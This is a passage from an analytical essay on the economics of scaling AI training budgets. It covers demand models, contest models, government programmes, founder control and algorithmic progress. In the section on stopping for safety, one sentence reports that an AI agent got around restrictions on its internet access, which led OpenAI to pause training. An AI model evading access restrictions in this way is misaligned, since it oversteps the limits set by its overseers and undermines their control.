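Suppose first that V = a·ln C, so that every doubling of compute adds the same value. The next unit of compute adds a/C, which equals its price p when total spending, pC, equals a. The developer should therefore spend the same amount, a, whatever the price. If a is $1 billion and the price of compute halves, the developer should still spend $1 billion and train a model with twice the compute.

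Suppose instead that V = b·C^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. The next unit adds γb·C^(γ−1), and setting this equal to p gives pC = γV. The developer should spend a fixed share γ of the model's value on compute, and its best budget is

pC = (γb)^(1/(1−γ)) · p^(−γ/(1−γ)).

In this case, the best budget rises as the price falls. Halving the price raises the best budget by 19% if γ is 0.2, doubles it if γ is 0.5, and multiplies it by 16 if γ is 0.8.

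In the last case, the model is worth nothing below a compute threshold C₀ and v at or above it. The developer should spend exactly pC₀ if that is less than v, and otherwise nothing.

| Value of the model | Best spending | Effect of halving the price of compute |
|---|---|---|
| a·ln C | a | Same spending, twice the compute |
| b·C^0.5 | b²/(4p) | Twice the spending, four times the compute |
| v once C reaches C₀ | pC₀ or nothing | Half the spending if the model was already worth building; otherwise it may become worth building |

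Cheaper compute can therefore raise spending, lower it or leave it unchanged. Real demand combines these shapes because individual tasks have thresholds, while the time professionals save rises roughly with the logarithm of compute.

Recent spending allows a rough estimate of γ. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, while better chips and algorithms make effective compute about 4.2 times cheaper each year. If developers have been spending the right amount and b has stayed constant, γ is about 0.47. But γ could well be lower, because developers may be spending too much and b may be growing as more people find uses for the same model.

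### A developer with no rivals

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive the value of a large language model (LLM) from assumptions about its customers. They assume that the developer has a monopoly and chooses the number of parameters n (the model's weights), the number of training tokens d, and the number of tokens t that it sells. Some letters below differ from theirs to avoid clashes with those above.

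The model's quality is

q = min{u·n^α, w·d^β},

where u and w measure how efficiently the developer uses parameters and data, and α and β are both about 0.3. Because the smaller term determines quality, adding parameters without adding data is a waste of money.

Each customer needs a minimum quality and has no use for a worse model. The number of customers at each minimum follows a power law, 1/q^(1+κ). The highest price anyone will pay for a token is ω·f(q), where ω measures the strength of demand and

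f(q) = (1 − q^(−κ))/κ, or ln q if κ = 0.

At κ = −1, demand rises linearly with quality, so each improvement attracts as many new customers as the last. At κ = 0, each doubling of quality attracts the same number of new customers. Above zero, demand approaches a ceiling. Hao and Merrill exclude values below −1, at which each improvement would attract more new customers than the last.

The price also falls by δ for every extra token sold. Training takes 6nd operations, answering takes 2nt, and a dollar buys E operations. Training data are free. The developer's profit is therefore

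π = t·[ω·f(q) − δt] − (6nd + 2nt)/E.

For any given model, the developer should sell [ω·f(q) − 2n/E]/(2δ) tokens. It should also keep parameters and data in balance, which makes d proportional to n when α and β are equal, so training compute grows with n². The remaining choice, n, has no exact general solution, so Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the best training budget can grow.

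If demand is linear in quality, the best budget grows no faster than E^1.86, and if demand is logarithmic, it grows no faster than E. These limits are converted to yearly rates by assuming that hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold.

| Demand | Upper limit on yearly spending growth, hardware improving | Upper limit, hardware stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in quality (κ = −1) | 8.6-fold | 4.8-fold |
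| Logarithmic in quality (κ = 0) | 4.1-fold | 3-fold |

(The paper prints 7.59 and 4.66 in the first row, but its own formulas give 8.6 and 4.8 when α is 0.3.)

Hao and Merrill compare these limits with the growth of training compute, which is fivefold a year. They conclude that this growth is too fast if demand is logarithmic, and that it would be optimal at a κ of about −0.77, where demand is almost linear. But the fivefold figure measures growth in operations, while the limits apply to spending. Spending has grown only about 3.6-fold a year, which is within both limits as long as hardware keeps improving, so the comparison doesn't show that developers are overspending.

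It also doesn't show that they are spending the right amount, because the limits are loose. If we ignore the cost of inference, we can solve the linear case approximately by hand. A better model sells more tokens at a higher price, so revenue rises with q², where q is quality. Quality rises with n^0.3 and compute with n², so revenue rises with C^0.3. This is the earlier power function with γ = 0.3. If effective compute gets 4.1 times cheaper every year, the best budget grows about 1.8-fold a year.

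That is far below the 8.6-fold limit, partly because Hao and Merrill apply a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency directly to u and w. Such a gain means that the same model takes a third of the compute, but with exponents of 0.3, their method cuts the compute needed for a given quality about 39-fold a year.

Even the most favourable demand assumption in this calculation would not justify current spending growth in a market of fixed size. That spending growth would be justified if the amount customers would pay for a model of given quality also grew by about 60% a year. Such growth is plausible while people are still discovering the product, but it has to slow once most potential customers use it.

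The results are very different when data run short. If the developer has only D tokens, extra parameters add nothing to quality, so it trains the largest model the data can support and stops. The cost of that run is proportional to D²/E. Doubling the data would quadruple spending, while better hardware would reduce it by about 27% a year by making the same run cheaper. Hao and Merrill conclude that if data already limit today's runs, spending is clearly growing too fast.

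This conclusion depends on two simplifications. The economic model assumes that parameters cannot replace data, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law they partly can, so a larger AI model would still be somewhat better. The economic model also treats data as free, so its developer cannot buy more, although real developers do.

Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that the value of intelligence rises super-exponentially and that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop". Hao and Merrill point out that Altman has an obvious interest in this view and that the claim about value isn't well defined. Their model nevertheless allows training budgets to grow exponentially, as long as hardware or algorithms keep improving exponentially and data don't run out.

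Tim Dettmers argued in a blog post the same year that hardware progress will stall at physical limits, which will restrict scaling. Hao and Merrill agree that stalled hardware would restrict scaling. Fivefold growth in compute would then require fivefold growth in spending, which is above even the 4.8-fold limit. The confusion between dollars and operations doesn't affect this result, because the two grow at the same rate when hardware stalls. By the rougher calculation above, the best budget would still grow about 1.6-fold a year if algorithms kept improving.

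Assuming a monopoly has the opposite effect. A monopolist that stops improving its model loses no customers to a rival, so competing developers may rationally keep scaling after a monopolist would have stopped.

### Why GATE recommends $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) is a model of the world economy in which an imaginary planner decides how much to invest in AI. The planner counts the benefit to everyone, whereas a developer counts only what it can collect from customers.

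The planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The money for AI buys chips, chip factories, and research into better hardware and algorithms. Some of the resulting compute trains models, which determines what share of human work tasks AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks and increase output, and the planner can reinvest part of the increase in AI. According to the accompanying technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), the planner in the standard version foresees the future perfectly and faces a penalty for expanding capacity too quickly.

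*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, the planner should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is 24% of world output and about 35 times what the four largest technology companies are spending on all capital projects in 2026. The investment is this large because full automation would let AI do much of the work for which the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI eventually produced that whole amount every year, bringing full automation forward by six months would repay the $25 trillion.

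Potlogea and Ho tested whether more realistic assumptions would lower the figure. Assuming that investors ignore most of the benefits AI research brings to others hardly changed the first year's investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. Investment fell only to about 15% of world output, because an even chance of such large gains is still very valuable.

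Potlogea and Ho don't believe GATE's numbers. Its default settings imply that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Actual investors may be spending less than GATE implies they should because they expect to capture only a small part of the gains, because they fear regulation or special taxes, or because nobody knows what it costs to automate physical work. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho could not determine which explanation matters most.

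When Epoch AI launched GATE, it warned against reading the results as precise predictions. One problem is that software replaces people in every kind of task in the model, although many tasks would require robots. Epoch AI later called the $25 trillion figure dubious in its work on construction delays. Potlogea and Ho still take the simulations as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against AI's possible harms.

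That evidence is weak because GATE assumes that every task can be automated with enough compute and innovation, which is what investors are unsure about. Even if the assumption is right, GATE doesn't show when companies will stop scaling, because its planner counts every gain to consumers, while a developer facing competition may have to pass most of the gains on to its customers.

### Training once and running many copies

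A developer pays to train a model once, however many copies it then runs. Epoch AI has shown how this can make a doubling of compute more than double output. Let T be training compute and I inference compute. Running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much work. A model trained with ten times the compute can also do the same work with 10^c times less inference. Together these two assumptions imply that output is proportional to

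I·T^c.

Earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with considerable uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer that uses 10²⁶ operations each for training and inference could double its output by running twice as many copies of its model. If it also doubled its training compute, its output would quadruple, even though its total compute had only doubled.

At a constant price per unit of work, revenue would rise faster than cost for ever, and the developer should never stop. Epoch AI leaves price changes out of the basic argument, but they determine whether a stopping point exists. Suppose that cutting the price by 1% raises sales by η%. Revenue is then proportional to output^(1−1/η). If c is 1, output rises with the square of compute, and revenue rises with

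C^(2(1−1/η)).

Scaling has a stopping point only if this exponent is below 1, which requires η to be less than 2. If η is 1.5, the exponent is about 0.67, and halving the price of compute would quadruple the best budget. If η is 1.2, the exponent is about 0.33, and the same price cut would raise the best budget by only about 41%.

With existing techniques, training and inference compute can also be traded against each other over only a few orders of magnitude. Increasing returns can continue beyond that range if training and inference grow together, but not indefinitely, because any computer needs at least about one operation to produce a new token. For any task, there is probably some amount of training beyond which a model barely improves.

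Epoch AI also describes an economy in which AI makes computer chips and uses all of them to make more. With c at 1, doubling both the number of chips and the training compute would double the growth rate. This toy model assumes that chips never wear out and nothing else runs short, so it shows what the mechanism could do on its own, not what is likely to happen.

### When AI spending takes capital from everything else

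If AI spending keeps growing faster than the economy, it will eventually have to take money away from other investment. Martens extrapolated the cost trend of 2016–2023 and estimated that one leading developer's computing infrastructure could cost $500 billion by 2030. Five such developers would need $2.5 trillion, about 7% of the roughly $36 trillion he expected the world to invest that year. (The paper gives this as 7% of world GDP, but by its own figures the share of GDP is 1.7%.) By 2035 the same trend would require $250 trillion, more than the $156 trillion he expected the whole world to produce.

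To decide whether a rising share would be good or bad for growth, Martens uses economist William Nordhaus's work on economies in which one sector improves much faster than the rest. When a product gets cheaper faster than people increase their use of it, its share of the economy shrinks. Growth then depends increasingly on slowly improving sectors, a problem economist William Baumol called cost disease. If use grows faster than the price falls, the share rises and growth can speed up. This second outcome corresponds to any γ above zero in the simple model of a developer's budget.

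Nordhaus looked for signs of such an acceleration in US data. The share of computers, software and other information capital was rising, but so slowly that an acceleration was at least a century away. His data predate generative AI, and spending on AI has grown much faster since. That could bring the date forward, but only if the spending also raises output. Otherwise AI would use up capital that could have built houses or factories.

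Martens estimates how large an economy would have to be for AI developers to recover a $1 trillion investment within a year. Suppose AI makes the non-digital 90% of the economy 3% more productive, which adds 2.7% to GDP. If developers captured the whole gain, they would need an economy of $37 trillion. If they captured half, they would need one of about $74 trillion, roughly the size of all the advanced economies together. Martens therefore considers $1 trillion a likely choke point. JPMorgan expects the largest cloud companies alone to spend more than that in 2027.

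His test is too strict for a single year's investment, because a productivity gain lasts beyond that year. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, a gain of about 0.8% would be enough. But an industry that spends $1 trillion every year will eventually have five years of equipment to pay for, which requires a lasting gain of about 4%. Martens cites two forecasts for roughly the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.5%, and economists at Goldman Sachs expected nearly 10%. The investment would easily pay off under the Goldman Sachs forecast but not under Acemoglu's.

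Martens warned that poor returns could bring on an AI winter, but he thinks it somewhat more likely that new hardware or new kinds of model will reduce the need for ever larger budgets. He thinks faster economy-wide growth is the least likely outcome, unless AI becomes able to automate the work of automation.

### When AI speeds up its own research

AI already does part of the research that improves AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this effect has to be before progress accelerates with no growth in compute or in the number of researchers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

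r · s · k > 1.

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second factor, s, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher. The third, k, is the number of ECI points gained for each proportional increase in effective compute.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate k at 6.5 from Epoch AI's data. For successive rounds of improvement not to weaken, an extra point must raise research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). That increase would make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would make the next model another point better.

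The best available figure is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

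Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also depends on experiments that a faster engineer can't speed up. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which over the same 16 points would be only 2–4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the reported 9% would exceed it. If research effort has recently grown tenfold while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would be about 32%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort is growing faster.

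In a research note on the work, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and says that an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and this effect may be growing. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers at research decisions half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. But many algorithmic improvements may help only in larger training runs, and the easiest improvements may soon run out.

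Revenue creates a second loop, because a better model earns more money, which the developer can use to train a still better one. With the same k, this loop would sustain itself if each point raised revenue by about 15% and the developer's compute grew in proportion. OpenAI's revenue rose about 8% per point in 2025. Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth was roughly at the threshold, but its 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026 works out to about 11% per point.

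The strengths of the two loops can be added together. If each point adds 9% to research effort, the research loop has 0.56 of the strength it would need alone. OpenAI's revenue loop had 0.52 in 2025, so together they would just pass the test. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this combined condition, and both inputs are on the high side. If a point adds only 4% to research effort, and better models caused only half of the revenue growth, the sum is about 0.54. A third loop, in which revenue pays for more experiments, would add to either total. Loops that depend on money are also slower than the research loop, because they require new data centres, which take time to build.

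A developer can benefit from faster research long before it becomes self-sustaining. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. If one extra point made that work 9% more productive, the gain would be worth nearly $900 million every six months. On a $500 million training run, one more point costs about $100 million today, or about $1 billion if the surrounding experiments have to grow in proportion. A developer could therefore profit from a better model even if customers would not pay more for it.

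This only postpones the question of revenue. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may get better at narrow, easily checked work such as optimising code, but not much better at the work the wider economy pays for. A developer's research would then become cheaper, but its products wouldn't earn more.

### Which assumptions have been measured

Researchers can best measure the technical inputs to these economic models, such as the trend in hardware prices and the relation between compute and capability. But most of the models depend at least as much on how buyers will respond to AI systems that don't exist yet.

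| Model | What drives the answer | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Merrill | How quickly demand for quality levels off, and whether data run out | Nobody has measured the demand curve; scaling exponents and hardware trends have published estimates |
| GATE | Whether enough compute can automate every task | An assumption; only the size of the prize, world labour pay, is known |
| Training once, running many copies | The trade between training and inference, and how sales respond to price | Research gives a rough value for the first; the basic argument sets the second aside |
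| Martens | The productivity gain, and the share developers capture | Forecasts of the gain differ about twentyfold; the half share is an assumption |
| Cunningham and colleagues | How much research effort one more point of capability adds | Only surveys of AI users; the effect of compute on capability is much better measured |

AI companies could narrow some of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and suggest randomised trials of how much a better model speeds up research. A developer could also run a trial with customers, randomly offering some of them the older model at a lower price, to help measure the value of the next step.

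## Reasons to keep scaling without a commercial return

In the economic models above, a developer stops adding compute once the next unit would return less than it costs. Some people who decide on AI spending have other reasons to continue. Executives may fear losing to a rival more than wasting money, governments may want their country to have the strongest AI, and some founders believe advanced AI is worth building regardless of what it earns.

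### Companies that fear falling behind

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He added that Alphabet could find other uses for any surplus data centres. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. According to the investor Gavin Baker, Google co-founder Larry Page has told colleagues that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race.

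Zuckerberg has acted on this view. In late 2025 he was preparing to spend $100–200 billion on infrastructure before anyone had seen results from the model it was meant to support, according to Jawa Pos' *Zuckerberg Akui Meta Siapkan USD 200 Miliar* (2026). His head of AI, Alexandr Wang, told him the research looked promising but success wasn't guaranteed. Susan Li, the finance chief, repeatedly warned Wang that failure would badly hurt the company's finances. In April 2026 Meta raised the top of its spending forecast for the year to $145 billion. When asked how this would produce results, Zuckerberg said he didn't have "a very precise plan" for how each product would grow, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta shares slide as investors weigh Big Tech's AI spending spree*.

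Economists often describe such races with a contest model named after Gordon Tullock. Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Rival i spends x_i, which it can't recover, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, X. Its expected profit is

V·x_i/X − x_i.

If the rivals are equal and each maximises its own profit, each spends V(n−1)/n², and together they spend

X = V(n−1)/n.

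| Rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 75% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

Four rivals competing for a $4 trillion prize would each spend $750 billion. The winner would make a profit of $3.25 trillion, and the other three would lose everything they spent. Each would still be right to enter, because a one-in-four chance of winning gives it an expected profit of $250 billion. They would spend the same amount if they instead divided the $4 trillion in proportion to their spending.

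Total spending rises further if a small lead in spending greatly improves a rival's chance of winning. If each rival's chance is proportional to x_i^r instead of to its spending x_i, total spending is r times as large, as long as nobody expects a loss. Four rivals therefore spend the full value of the prize between them when r reaches 4/3. If the highest spender always wins, equal rivals together spend the full value of the prize on average, and sometimes more.

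Companies can choose to spend even when they expect a loss. In an invented example, four companies compete for $1 trillion of new profit, and the three losers each lose $500 billion of their existing business. Winning is therefore worth $1.5 trillion more than losing, so each company spends about $281 billion. The total is $1.125 trillion, which is more than the new profit. Each company expects to end up $406 billion worse off than before the contest, but one that stayed out would be $500 billion worse off. This is one way to understand Pichai's comparison, since Alphabet has a search business to protect.

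Real competition in AI is probably less wasteful than in the contest model, where the rivals' spending changes only who gets the prize. In practice, spending can also make the prize larger by producing more useful AI models, and a company that falls behind can rent its data centres to others. Amodei expects three or four developers to share the market.

Shareholders once added to the pressure to keep spending. Martens described AI investment in 2024 as a game of chicken, in which investors marked down any company that showed signs of slowing. By 2026 investors were more selective. In April, Meta's shares fell 7% after it raised its spending plans, while Alphabet's rose 7% although it also planned to spend more. Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 63%, which gave investors evidence of a return. In October, Alphabet's shares fell despite even faster cloud growth. Managers may still fear falling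 behind, but they can no longer count on shareholders to reward them for spending more.

### What a government could buy

A government may value AI for military advantages that bring in no revenue. Martens calls this the "China factor" and describes the United States and China as being in an arms race that neither can abandon, whatever the cost. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China made an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

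In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run a national AI programme could carry out. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. At the height of the Apollo programme, NASA received 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at Apollo's level, with 80% going to hardware and each dollar buying 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. A 100-day training run on all the chips bought would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would allow a run half as large.

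A second calculation, which extended the trend in Nvidia's US sales, gave about 27 million H100 equivalents and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho concluded from the two calculations that a national project could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That run would be around 500 times the size of the largest known when they wrote, and would come about two years ahead of the existing trend.

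Power would be a small part of the total cost. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho estimate that gas plants with that capacity would cost about $8 billion. Getting the power quickly would be harder than paying for it. The government could shorten the wait with the Defense Production Act, which lets it put urgent orders ahead of others. It invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

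The estimate is optimistic in several ways. Berg and Ho left out the effect of such a large order on chip prices. They also acknowledged that developers need time for smaller experiments before a much larger run, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the government most wanted them.

Private companies alone have since matched Apollo's spending as a share of the economy. AI-related data centres, computing hardware and networking equipment accounted for about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and all computing infrastructure for about 1.5%, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). A government could double the AI spending by adding another 0.8% of GDP, but high-bandwidth memory is sold out through 2027, so much of the added money would go on higher prices or on chips that private developers would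 otherwise have bought.

Pooling existing chips could help sooner than new funding. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing the country's AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and advance scaling by about a year. But the chips would stop serving paying customers, so the government would have to compensate the chips' owners or force them to accept the loss.

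### Removing obstacles and paying the bill

Governments have so far done more to remove obstacles to scaling than to pay for it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. Such measures ease a supply limit by shortening the wait for power and buildings. They can reduce costs somewhat, but they don't make customers pay more for the next model.

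The first investors in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan that Trump announced in January 2025, included SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. A state-linked investor like MGX can wait longer than most for a profit, and may accept a lower one if the investment also gives its country access to chips and models.

China has put public money into its chip industry more directly. Its third national chip fund, established in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Alphabet spent more than that on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Local governments and state banks also finance China's chip industry, so the fund is only part of the country's support, but a public programme would still have to be much larger than the fund to replace private spending.

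Military contracts are smaller still. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the four contracts would equal at most about 5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Depending on such a customer can also be risky. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. A federal court ruled in August 2026 that the declaration was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A government that wants powerful AI may therefore pressure a developer without paying for its next model.

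### Founders who believe in what they are building

Anthropic's founders had reasons beyond profit to build frontier models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) reported that the company believes leading on safety requires building advanced systems as well as studying them. Co-founder Dario Amodei also has a personal reason to want faster medical research. His father died of a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) quotes him calling himself "one of the most bullish" about how quickly AI would improve.

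Such beliefs also affect commercial judgements. Suppose a $10 billion training run might lead to AI that automates research and earns its owner $2 trillion. An investor who puts the chance at 1% expects $20 billion and would fund the run, while one who puts it at 0.1% expects $2 billion and would refuse. Both want a return, but past sales cannot show which estimate is right. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a $1 trillion training cluster in "IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. A plan on that scale depends heavily on expected capabilities, because existing products could not justify it.

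Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as combining this belief with the fear that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company as calling a continuous series of overlapping releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". The company also told investors that customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, depends on new models.

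If Anthropic is right, automating research is partly a commercial necessity. A developer that believes this may keep spending even after ordinary returns have disappeared, because it compares the cost of the next model with the loss of the whole company. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

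### Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders

Anthropic investors who object to scaling without a commercial return have little say. Seven of the company's founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The seven decide by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them control the result, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the company's public mission, elects most of the board.

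The seven founders' share of the votes is much larger than their financial stake. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, which carry another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the founders have about 61% of the votes but own roughly an eighth of the company, based on a total of 13.3 billion shares. Selling more shares to outsiders would not dilute the special share's voting power, because it doesn't depend on an economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The arrangement also makes it harder to take over the company or remove its directors.

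Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* cites an example from the prospectus, the company's decision not to develop image and video generators. Anthropic considered them commercially attractive but wanted the compute for research and safety. Its founders could likewise decide to train a model that shareholders considered a waste of money.

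Zuckerberg has similar freedom at Meta. The company plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which will let it pay for acquisitions and staff while he keeps control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026).

A founder with voting control can decide how to spend the money a company already has, but can't make anyone invest more. A shareholder who can't outvote Zuckerberg can still sell her shares or refuse to buy new ones. At the end of September Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and securities, little more than half of what it expected to invest in 2026. It had also just spent more cash than it brought in, for the first time in over a decade. Because Meta plans to sell more shares, investors have some influence even if their votes don't count.

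### How far the money goes

If the cost of each new model keeps multiplying, even a very generous backer postpones the limit by only a few years. Suppose commercial investors would stop at a certain budget and a backer with other motives would pay k times as much. If the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, the backer's money extends scaling by

t = ln k / ln g years.

| Backer's budget compared with the commercial limit | Costs grow 2.4-fold a year | Costs grow 3.6-fold a year |
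|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 times | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 100 times | 5.3 years | 3.6 years |

At the faster rate, a government programme that began at Apollo's 0.8% of GDP would need to spend about 10% after two years. Taxpayers may not support this, since voters backed limits on data centres in November 2026.

A constant annual loss is much easier to sustain than a growing one. The US government could fund a $100 billion training run every year with about 0.3% of GDP, if it considered the result important enough. Even at constant spending, better chips and algorithms would make each new model more capable than the last. Non-commercial backers could therefore keep frontier development going for a long time after companies stopped increasing their budgets, but they could not keep spending growing at the recent pace.

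Companies have less room to keep scaling without a commercial return. Among the four large technology companies, only Microsoft still had cash left over in the third quarter of 2026, and its finance chief said that it too would use additional sources of funding when these looked attractive. Musk said in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX also rents out computing capacity, but CoreWeave's 18% bond yield a month later was consistent with his claim. Lenders evidently weren't willing to lend at ordinary interest rates on the strength of the founders' beliefs.

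The total cost also matters more as it grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, and that expanding compute production faster would require dramatic economic changes. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, somebody will have to pay for that expansion.

Anthropic can probably accept losses for longer than most companies. If its revenue stopped growing, its cash and bank credit would cover its existing compute commitments until about 2030, by the earlier calculation. That would give its founders several years to prove investors wrong, but the money would not cover a tenfold increase in those commitments.

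### Stopping for safety

People who care about more than profit may also stop scaling before the money runs out. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen safeguards. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

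On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to "business or political pressure". Founder control makes that promise more credible, because shareholders can't vote him out for keeping it. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after he called on the industry to slow down. The company said his call was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own.

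In the contest model, a developer that slows down alone loses money. If one of the four rivals for the $4 trillion prize halves its spending, it saves $375 billion, but its chance of winning falls from 25% to about 14%, which lowers its expected winnings by $429 billion. If all four halve their spending, each saves $375 billion and keeps the same chance of winning. An agreement to slow down could therefore make every developer richer as well as safer, provided each could check that the others were complying.

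Safety pauses make an economic limit harder to recognise. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in September and was struggling to raise money by December. An observer who saw only a gap between its model releases could easily attribute the whole delay to a lack of funds.

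## What happens to capability if spending stops growing

If developers stopped increasing their budgets, cheaper computation and better algorithms would still improve their models. The size of the slowdown would depend mainly on whether researchers can find those algorithms without increasingly large computers.

### Progress on a flat budget

Effective compute grows each year by the product of three factors: growth in spending, in price-performance and in algorithmic efficiency. With the rates used so far, that is

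3.6 × 1.4 × 3 ≈ 15.

If spending stays flat, the first factor drops to 1 and effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, and the logarithm of 4.2 is 53% of the logarithm of 15, so models would still improve at about half the old pace. The ECI would rise about 8 points a year instead of 15.

Algorithmic progress might slow as well. If its rate halved on a logarithmic scale, the yearly gain would fall from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold (the square root of 3). Effective compute would then grow 2.4-fold a year, about a third of the old pace.

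*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses slightly different rates: 2.5-fold for spending, 1.5-fold for price-performance and threefold for algorithms, or about 11-fold in total. At those rates, progress would continue at 62% of its previous pace if spending stopped growing, because spending accounts for a smaller share of the total growth.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three factors. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Amodei's guess in 2025 was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about sixfold by its main method and a central estimate of tenfold by a more direct method, though individual results from the direct method range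 from 2-fold to 400-fold.

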